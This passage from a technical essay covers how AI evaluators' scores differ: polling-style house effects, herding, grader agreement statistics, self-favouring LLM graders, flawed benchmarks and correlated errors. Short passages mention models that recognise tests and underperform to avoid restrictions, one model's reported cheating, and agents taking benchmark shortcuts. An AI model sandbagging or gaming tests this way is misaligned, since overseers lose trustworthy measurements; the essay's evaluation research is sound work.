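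In the two-subject example, the prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between subjects is below about 0.2 in log-odds, or 5 points near a score of 50%. With thousands of answers, the prior had little effect on the estimate. With three evaluators and a few results each, the same prior could lead analysts to underestimate real differences, since changing the scaffold alone can shift SWE-bench Verified scores by much more than 5 points. Analysts can check for this by trying several priors. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did so and got similar answers each time, but they had polls from 608 elections.

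Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two AI models as equivalent if one's range of plausible scores lies entirely within the other's. This rule would be risky for comparing evaluators, because an evaluator with only ten results has a very wide range, which could contain another's range even if the two evaluators are not equivalent.

### What AI evaluators can do that pollsters cannot

AI evaluators can rerun a test under the same conditions as long as the developer hasn't changed the model, whereas pollsters can't because opinions change and a second poll reaches different people. An evaluator can also use another evaluator's prompt or scaffold to see which one causes a gap between their results. Evaluators can repeat the Florida experiment with little effort by exchanging a model's outputs and grading them separately. Singapore, the UK and the US found the fault in Singapore's GSM8K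 pipeline by reading one another's logs, and a statistical estimate of a house effect could not have found it.

Pollsters, however, have more measurements of the same thing. Jackman had 66 polls of one electorate, whereas very few pairings of an AI model and a benchmark have scores from more than one party. If evaluators have no models in common, their house effects can't be separated from differences between the models. For example, if A tests models 1 and 2 and B tests models 3 and 4, B's higher average could mean that B scores generously or that models 3 and 4 are better.

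Evaluators that have tested no models in common can still be compared through a chain of shared models. If A and B have both tested model 2, and B and C have both tested model 3, A can be compared with C through B. But each link adds its own random error and effects specific to each pairing of evaluator and model. The shared models also need to be typical of what the evaluators usually test. If B publishes results only for models that work well in its scaffold, its house effect will look too high.

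Evaluators sometimes know roughly how their scores compare with those of others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and names its system prompt, scaffold and token budget as likely causes. It does not say how much lower.

### A different bias or a different quantity?

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones show how hard it can be to compare evaluators. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed one is available only through its developer's services. The lag is usually measured as the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

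Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for different subjects. AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags from a general index by the company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag (months) |
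|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading ones since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Leading ones, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | about 8 |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
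| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 |

A house effect that shifts every model's score equally cannot explain why CAISI and Epoch AI found different lags between open-weight and closed models, one of four months and the other of eight. If an evaluator scores every model 6 points too low, the open-weight model still matches the same closed model as before, so the lag stays the same. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues make a similar point about polls, where a constant bias cancels out when analysts look only at changes in support. The difference between the two lags must therefore come from something that affects open-weight and closed models differently, or from a difference in what the evaluators measured.

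There is good evidence that the evaluators measured different things. Epoch AI's own estimates of the lag range from 4 to about 7 months, depending on the subject. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also vary by subject. The model scored within 2 points of Claude Opus 4.6, or ahead of it, on all five mathematics and science benchmarks. It was 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 14 to 17 points behind on CAISI's hacking test, its private programming test and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A suite of only mathematics and science benchmarks would have shown hardly any lag behind Opus 4.6.

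CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them to suit the results. But it weights five subjects equally, and someone worried about cyberattacks and someone choosing a mathematics assistant could reasonably weight them differently.

Some bias may remain. The benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst do not appear in its developer's report, and two of them are not public. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers of open-weight models may train more heavily on material that resembles public tests, which would make the lag measured on those tests too short. Or the private tests may require abilities that these models lack. Secret questions written to match a public benchmark as closely as possible would help distinguish the two explanations.

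The same analysis raises a possible error in the other direction, since faults at the outside companies that run open-weight models for evaluators can make the models look worse. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's longer lag, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings and first checked that it could reproduce the developer's score on GPQA Diamond.

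AISI and Epoch AI both have figures for cybersecurity, but for different models released at different times. AISI and CAISI both evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, but their results cover different sets of subjects. No two rows in the table match closely enough to subtract one from the other. AISI and CAISI have since worked together, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A joint evaluation can reveal a difference between them only if each publishes its own scores for the same tests.

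### Herding

House effects are easiest to estimate when each evaluator publishes what it found. Pollsters sometimes make choices that bring their results closer to what everyone expects, which is called herding. Nate Cohn, who ran the Florida experiment for The Upshot, admitted that he would have dreaded publishing a ten-point lead for Clinton. Several defensible ways of weighting a poll give different answers, so a nervous pollster can choose one that gives a less surprising result without making up any data.

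Herding makes evaluators look more alike than they are. Suppose A, B and C measure 60, 66 and 54 for a model and publish in that order. If B and C each shift their score halfway toward the average of the scores already published, the published scores are 60, 63 and 57.75. The apparent house effects of B and C are then less than half their real size.

It can also spread a mistake. If the developer had published a score of 70 first, and each of the three evaluators had moved its score halfway toward the average of those already published, their scores would be about 65, 67 and 61. Their average would be 64, four points above what they had measured, and the developer's figure would seem to have outside support.

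Results that agree more closely than random error allows are a sign of herding. Independent polls of 800 people should typically differ from their average by 1.8 points, even if they all use the same methods. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found more variation than sampling predicts, so herding did not make the polls agree that closely overall, but it could still have hidden part of the differences between companies.

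AI evaluators have similar opportunities. They usually know the developer's score, and they are likely to search harder for faults when their own result is far from it. Singapore was right to correct its pipeline for GSM8K, and CAISI had good reason to compare its GPQA Diamond score with DeepSeek's. But if evaluators stop looking for faults once the scores match, they will correct errors that move their scores away from the developer's and keep errors that move them closer.

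Published scores provide only weak evidence about whether evaluators are herding. Epoch AI's scores for eight models on GPQA Diamond were very close to the published ones. Judged by Epoch's standard errors, agreement that close would occur by chance only about 7% of the time. But those standard errors are too large for comparing two parties that use the same questions, so the scores should agree more closely than the errors imply even without herding. Some organisations do publish conflicting results, such as GPT-5's scores on MATH-500.

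The scores evaluators got before seeing anyone else's would be better evidence. The institutes published these scores for GSM8K, which is why outsiders know about Singapore's fault.

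## Agreement between the graders who score the outputs

House effects are estimated by comparing evaluators' scores, but each score combines many verdicts on single outputs. Comparing the verdicts can reveal disagreements that don't show up in the scores. If two graders each pass 87 of the same 100 transcripts, they report the same score even if each failed a different 13.

Some verdicts need almost no judgement. A program can check whether an agent found the hidden string in a hacking task, and two evaluators with the same answer key will nearly always agree. Judgement matters more for questions of degree or meaning, such as whether a reply to a suicidal user is safe, or whether an agent that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question has complied.

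### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs that two graders judge the same way. It can be high even if the graders ignore the outputs. Two graders who each pass 95% of outputs at random will agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that $p_e$ is calculated by multiplying the two graders' rates for each category and adding the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

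Suppose two graders both pass 80 of 100 transcripts and both fail 5. Grader A alone passes another 7, and grader B alone passes another 8. They agree on 85%. A has passed 87 in all and B 88, so

$$p_e = 0.87 \times 0.88 + 0.13 \times 0.12 = 0.7812 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.7812}{1 - 0.7812} = 0.31$$

The graders agreed on 85% of the transcripts, but chance alone would have given 78%, so their agreement was only 7 of a possible 22 points above chance. Nearly all of it was on passes. Of the 20 transcripts that at least one grader failed, both failed only 5, which is worrying if the failures are the dangerous cases. If each grader had passed about half the transcripts and they had still agreed on 85%, kappa would have been 0.70.

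The value of kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also describes a definition in which each grader tosses a fair coin, which gives 0.70 for the original 100 transcripts. Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, gives 0.81. *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health*, which tested a tool for assessing health innovations, used a version of Gwet's statistic because kappa can be unexpectedly low compared with percentage agreement. An evaluator could report agreement on the same verdicts as 0.31, 0.70 or 0.81, so including the four counts helps readers.

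Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the verdicts at random. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing verdicts. On an ordered scale, it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Alpha is 0.32 in the example. By a common convention, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

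For numerical ratings, analysts often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which also measured how strongly repeated runs cluster by item. Here it is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs. If $\sigma_O^2$ is the variance between outputs, $\sigma_G^2$ the variance between graders' average ratings and $\sigma_R^2$ everything else, the values for one grader and for the mean of $k$ graders are

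$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_O^2}{\sigma_O^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_R^2} \qquad\qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_O^2}{\sigma_O^2 + (\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_R^2)/k}$$

If the ICC for one grader is 0.25, it is 0.50 for the mean of three graders' scores and 0.75 for the mean of nine. An evaluator who will use a single grader needs the single-grader ICC, and quoting the ICC for a mean makes each grader look more reliable than they are.

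### Noise, severity and principle

Graders may disagree because they are inconsistent, because one is stricter than another, or because they have different ideas of a good output. Averaging more gradings reduces the effect of inconsistency, and an analyst can estimate a difference in strictness and subtract it. If graders disagree about what makes an output good, somebody has to decide what the test is meant to measure.

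The direction of the disagreements is a first clue. The table compares the example above with another pair of graders who also agree on 85% of transcripts:

| | Splits in both directions | Splits in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80 | 70 |
| Both fail | 5 | 15 |
| Only A passes | 7 | 15 |
| Only B passes | 8 | 0 |
| Score according to A | 87% | 85% |
| Score according to B | 88% | 70% |
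| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Replacing grader A with grader B would lower the model's score by 15 points in the right-hand column, where B is simply stricter, but would change it by only one point in the left-hand column. Yet kappa is higher in the right-hand column, so a higher kappa doesn't mean that two graders will produce more similar scores.

Two graders may each fail replies that the other passes because they apply different standards, rather than because they grade inconsistently. For example, one might fail replies that lack a disclaimer while the other fails replies that sound cold. To tell which is happening, the evaluator can have each grader mark some of the transcripts again without seeing the earlier verdicts. Graders who apply different standards will mostly repeat their verdicts, but inconsistent graders will change many of them.

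### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Experts with similar training can still disagree a great deal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 language model replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, after a 90-minute session in which they practised with the rubric and discussed their differences.

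When all the ratings were pooled, the ICC was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist's ratings (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.29) and 0.53 for the mean of three psychiatrists' ratings (0.49 to 0.55). Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The pooled figure may overstate agreement, since six of the eight factors had a lower ICC on their own. If one factor generally gets high ratings and another gets low ones, pooling probably counts that difference as agreement between the psychiatrists.

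But a low ICC can also mean that the outputs were similar in quality. The psychiatrists' ratings were typically about half a point from their average, which is not far on a five-point scale. If most of the replies were about equally good, $\sigma_O^2$ was small, and the same three psychiatrists might have had a much higher ICC on a mixture of excellent and terrible replies.

The lowest ICC, 0.09, was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system. Jafari and colleagues also report that raters disagreed most where the stakes were highest, but they measured this by the ratings' average distance from their mean rather than by ICC. That distance was 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for replies that might punish behaviour related to attention deficit disorder. The difference of 0.14 points has a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26, so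 it is probably real but small. Replies that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher figure than those about suicide, although the abstract calls suicide the most contested topic.

Much of the disagreement was consistent in direction. Expert A rated higher than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. Expert C gave 92% of the replies a 2 on boundaries, and explained in an interview that a reply had to remind users that it came from an AI and that an AI is not a professional to earn a high mark. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert B cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help.

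Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which further training would not reconcile. They make a good case for this on the boundaries factor. Their evidence on the other factors is weaker, because no psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent rating. The direction of the harm scale is also unclear, because 5 is the best rating on every factor in the methods section, but a high harm rating means more harm in the results. If the methods section is right, Expert C, supposedly the strictest, found the replies less harmful than the other psychiatrists did.

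A better rubric could also have removed part of the dispute about boundaries by asking separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The three graders would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about which of these a model should do, but the evaluator could then decide that openly instead of averaging the graders' views into a score.

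### A stricter reviewer and a hidden improvement

Differences in how severely graders score cause particular trouble when the graders change during a study. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by a voice-and-video agent between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings from every fortnightly batch. A second joined in May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on, and a third scored part of one batch.

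The batch in which an interview took place explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The reviewer therefore explained far more of the variance than the timing of the interview did. Most of the variance remained unexplained, because interviews differ and individual scores are noisy.

The second reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first in the same batches (standard error 0.05). As a result, the unadjusted scores showed almost no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month). When adjusted for reviewer, the agent's scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month (95% interval roughly 0.06 to 0.14). The first reviewer's scores alone rose by 0.12 a month, which supports the adjustment.

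A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the first about delays in the agent's responses but almost the same on whether the video froze. Zhang and Esposito suggest that strictness affects questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, much more than records of events. The second reviewer was stricter overall but reported critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often.

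The two reviewers scored different recordings, so kappa can't be calculated. The estimate of how strictly each reviewer scored instead assumes that neither received more difficult interviews. It also can't be used to tell whether rising scores mean that the agent improved, both reviewers became more lenient, or the job candidates changed.

Zhang and Esposito recommend having two raters score part of every batch, and they treat each version of a grading model as a separate rater. Otherwise, an evaluator whose grading model changes between two tests could mistake the effect of that change for progress, just as the interviewing firm could have mistaken the effect of a new reviewer for stagnation.

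### Language models as graders

Language models are much cheaper graders than experts, but in the institutes' third joint exercise they disagreed with humans in about a quarter of cases. They also have their own biases. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* mentions preferences for longer answers, for particular styles and keywords, and for outputs from the grader's own model family.

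The institute's statistical framework estimates these biases together with the quality of the models under test. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set it out through a series of examples. Combining the terms from several of them gives

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, item}}$$

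$\phi$ is a position on a hidden continuous scale, and cut-off points divide that scale into the marks graders can give, such as 1 to 10. The grader term measures how severely each grader marks. The term for each pairing of grader and model would show whether a grader favours particular models, and the term for each pairing of grader and item would show whether a grader treats certain questions differently. Analysts can add a term for answer length to check whether a grader rewards longer answers.

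The framework also helps to explain a low alpha. Dubois and colleagues simulate marks from the fitted model and calculate alpha, then subtract each grader's severity and calculate it again. In their example, alpha rose substantially from below zero, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity. All their data are simulated, so the examples show that the method can recover biases built into the data, but not how large real graders' biases are.

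The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries also had a negative alpha, −0.20. Subtracting Expert C's severity would probably bring alpha closer to zero without producing much agreement, because a rater who gives nearly every reply the same mark can't agree with anyone about which replies are better.

### Grading a model from the same provider

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), the physician Afrasyab measured favouritism with real graders. He deleted about half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models from different companies respond. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing. The same four models then graded all 200 replies.

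GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three graders passed 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 also passed other models' replies about 5 points more often than the other graders did, so general leniency explains about 5 points of the 16-point gap, but not the remaining 11 or so.

A regression that adjusts for each grader's severity estimates the effect for GPT-5.5 at +0.52 in log-odds (95% interval −0.10 to 1.35), so on its own it could be chance. For all four models together, the effect is +0.35 (0.16 to 0.56), enough to raise a pass rate of 70% to about 77%. Afrasyab also tried all 24 ways of pairing each grader with a model as its "own", and the real pairing gave the largest effect. The p-value is 1 in 24, or about 0.04, the lowest possible with four models.

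The study included only one model per company, so its results don't show whether graders favour their provider's models or just a familiar style of writing. The size of the bias probably depends on the task and the models, since *OPOR-Bench* found almost no bias when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 graded their own reports.

The choice of grader changed the ranking of the four models. As the only grader, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, which put it second best. The other companies' graders rated 30% of them overconfident, which put it third. But dropping any one grader from the panel of four did not change the panel's ranking, so evaluators can avoid much of the problem by not using a model as the only grader of its own replies.

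The four graders had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, a measure of agreement among more than two graders. Afrasyab calls this "moderate" in one place and "substantial" in another, which suggests that such labels mean little.

Two independent clinicians also judged 50 of the replies. They agreed on 74%, with a kappa of 0.47 (0.24 to 0.68). The kappa is modest mainly because one clinician was stricter, passing 52% of the replies while the other passed 70%, so 11 of their 13 disagreements were over replies that only the more lenient clinician passed. Afrasyab attributes the modest kappa partly to the large share of passes, but that can't explain much, because Gwet's AC1 is only 0.50.

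All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 points. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, by 14 points (4 to 26). So whether most of the models are too lenient depends on which clinician is the standard.

Some of the disagreement came from the test itself. Afrasyab's own audit found that 14 of 33 shortened messages were still answerable, so a confident reply to them might have been reasonable. The model graders were unanimous on 88% of the replies to messages that lacked important information, but on only 65% of the replies to messages that were still answerable.

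### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Kappa and alpha treat every disagreement as a failure of reliability. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that some items have no single right rating. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. A careful grader may accept both readings but can't record that on a form that allows only one answer.

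Suppose 100 people grade one comment. Fifty think only "not toxic" is reasonable, 20 think only "toxic" is, and 30 could accept either. If they must choose and the 30 divide evenly, 35 people will answer "toxic". If a model's judgments split the same way but it always answers "not toxic" when either answer is acceptable, it will answer "toxic" only 20% of the time. The model appears to disagree with the humans although the underlying judgments match. Answers can also match when the judgments differ, because 35 "toxic" answers could also come from 35 people who had no doubts.

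Guerdan and colleagues proved that nobody can recover graders' full views from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to answer when several verdicts fit. They also compared eight commercial models as graders on 11 tasks. On the toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the comparison used forced choices. When it allowed for several reasonable ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

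The 30% figure depends on an assumption about how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The researchers had only forced choices from humans, so they tried different rates within the range they had measured in models. When the rate was low, the best forced-choice measure worked nearly as well as the new one. It became noticeably worse once about 20 to 30% of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one.

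They first recommend writing instructions that cover doubtful cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, graders can mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items were enough to get most of the benefit.

Evaluators commonly make graders discuss their disagreements until they settle on one verdict. Discussion is useful when a grader has overlooked part of a transcript or misunderstood the rubric. But if both verdicts are defensible, the outcome may only reflect who is more persuasive or more senior. Jafari and colleagues warn that long calibration can end up measuring conformity.

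Forced agreement can conceal a house effect. If the graders at one institute agree to count partial compliance as a failure, and those at another agree to count it as a pass, each institute can report an excellent kappa while their scores for the same model could differ by, say, 15 points. Readers would learn more if both institutes published the score under each rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

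### Perfect agreement on a wrong rubric

Agreement measures consistency, and graders can be consistently wrong. Suppose a safety rubric says to pass any reply that opens with a warning, and 20 of 100 replies give a warning followed by harmful instructions. Two graders who follow the rubric exactly will give identical verdicts, so their kappa will be 1, but the model's safety score will be 20 points too high. A third grader who ignored the rubric and correctly failed those 20 replies would lower the agreement.

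Graders can also share a mistake that doesn't come from the rubric. All four of Afrasyab's model graders passed 31 of the replies that the clinicians judged, and the stricter clinician failed about a quarter of those.

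## Errors that all evaluators share

Evaluators can make the same mistakes, for example by using the same faulty answer key or by giving the model too little time. Averaging their results helps less when they share more of their error.

### How many evaluators a group is worth

Suppose each of $n$ evaluators makes an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

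$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

Independent evaluators would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number is how many independent evaluators would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine evaluators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ are together as informative as 1.8 independent evaluators. As more evaluators are added, this effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation it never exceeds two.

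To see this in points, let the shared error have a standard deviation of 4 points and each evaluator's individual error also 4. Half of the variance is then common to all of them, which makes the correlation 0.5. An analyst who sees only the scores sees only the individual errors, and will calculate the standard error from those:

| Evaluators | Standard error suggested by their spread | True standard error | Effective number |
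|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With nine evaluators, the analyst's 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.6 points either side of the average but would contain the true score only 46% of the time. With a hundred evaluators, the interval would be narrower and would contain the true score even less often.

Researchers can't estimate $\rho$ from the scores alone, because the error that all evaluators share cancels in every comparison between them. For the same reason, house effects don't determine the absolute level. Estimating $\rho$ requires cases with known answers. Researchers have such cases for individual graders, but very few for whole organisations.

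### Faulty questions and answer keys

Three experts independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified to keep faulty ones out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Most of the 82 had tests that reject correct solutions. In one case, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

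Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a model could honestly score at most about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Different scaffolds would not have exposed the faults, because the same tests grade every scaffold. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems. Choosing problems this way helps find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. METR found overly lenient tests by asking maintainers to review code that had passed.

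OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that unfinished solutions can pass. Models have reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so even if they solve every sound task, they must also be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

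Even mathematics problems with a single correct answer can contain errors that all evaluators share. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update a month later corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together are 42% of the original 350. Evaluators who used the old answer key would have marked many of the same correct answers wrong, however carefully they ran the model.

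Agent benchmarks can also leave a shortcut open to every model. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of runs on 15 such benchmarks. One agent, asked to construct an efficient sorting procedure, submitted a published design with no sign of having searched for one itself, and received full marks. Where the researchers could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. These were cases with a known shortcut, so the figures don't measure how inflated the benchmarks are overall. But a second evaluator running the same task with its own scaffold could easily have confirmed the inflated score.

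### Questions the model has seen before

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions or solutions during training, which is called contamination. Many developers train their models on the public software projects that SWE-bench's problems come from. In the 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced original fixes or details of problem descriptions.

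OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the release in which the real project had added it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark. The audit doesn't show how many of them the model solved from memory, or how much contamination raises scores overall.

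Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the total can look plausible even when both errors are present. The errors also interact. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution, so the score partly measures memory. An evaluator with secret questions would avoid the contamination but might then report a lower score than everyone else, in which case a table of house effects would make the only uncontaminated result look biased.

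### Limits that everyone works under

Outside evaluators often have similar budgets and access, so they can all underestimate a model's best performance by similar amounts. If nine of them had stopped the AI Security Institute's hacking test at 10 million tokens, their scores could have agreed closely even if the model does much better with 100 million. Many evaluators also use the older of OpenAI's two interfaces, and averaging their scores doesn't correct for any performance lost by using it.

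The developer may be able to use settings that nobody outside the company can. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* relays a comment by Elliot Glazer that OpenAI obtained its results on the benchmark with far longer reasoning time than users could get. This is weak evidence about one set of results. But if the comment is right, outside tests through the public service would all have underestimated what the model could do, although their scores might have been accurate for what users would get.

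Access before release creates a similar problem because the developer decides which version of the model evaluators receive, which safeguards are active and whether evaluators can see the model's reasoning. If the developer later improves the model, all the evaluators' results describe the older version. If the safeguards block part of a test, every evaluator may record refusals on tasks the model can do. Evaluators can disclose these conditions, but comparing results won't show them what they would have found with better access.

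A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It could refuse requests it would otherwise accept, or perform worse on a task where success would lead to restrictions. Every evaluator would then mistake its behaviour in tests for its behaviour in use. Making a test more like ordinary work can reveal a change in behaviour, but if the model recognises both versions as tests, it may behave the same way in each. In that case, agreement between evaluators would not show that the model behaves the same way in use.

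### Panels of language models

Correlated errors are easiest to measure in language models that grade outputs, because researchers can compare each verdict with a human label. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people.

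The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the group equivalent to 2.2 independent graders. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli calculated, allowing for some pairs being harder than others, that a majority vote of graders with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%.

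All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous agreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the other pairs.

Choosing graders from different companies did not make their errors independent. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent graders.

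Ambiguous sentences can't explain most of the correlation. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Its graders chose the better of two replies, and the table gives results for 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The ten open-weight graders are five small models, each used with two prompts. The mixed panel has six leading models and five small ones.

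| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Average grader's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight graders | 0.18 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from three companies and had an effective number of 1.4 graders. The ten open-weight graders had an effective number of 3.8 but were much less accurate. The effective number measures how much separate information a panel contains, not how accurate it is, so a panel of independent but poor graders can still be worse than one good grader. Hossain and colleagues claim in their introduction that mixing leading and small models gave the highest accuracy of any combination, but this is true only for their second dataset. On these pairs, the three leading models did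 better than the mixed panel.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation between accurate graders' errors. Suppose three graders make independent mistakes on 5% of items, and the reference label is wrong on another 4%. Whenever the graders correctly reject a wrong label, they all appear to make the same mistake. Their measured accuracy is then about 91%, and their errors appear to correlate at 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected their results, but they report this for the open-weight panel, whose many real errors would hide the effect. They also used the second version of RewardBench, which Kohli avoided because language models supplied some of its reference labels.

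Other studies make it unlikely that labels are the whole explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one leaderboard's data, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over three options. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Both kinds may read instructions too literally or have learned similar habits in training, but the study's data could not separate these causes.

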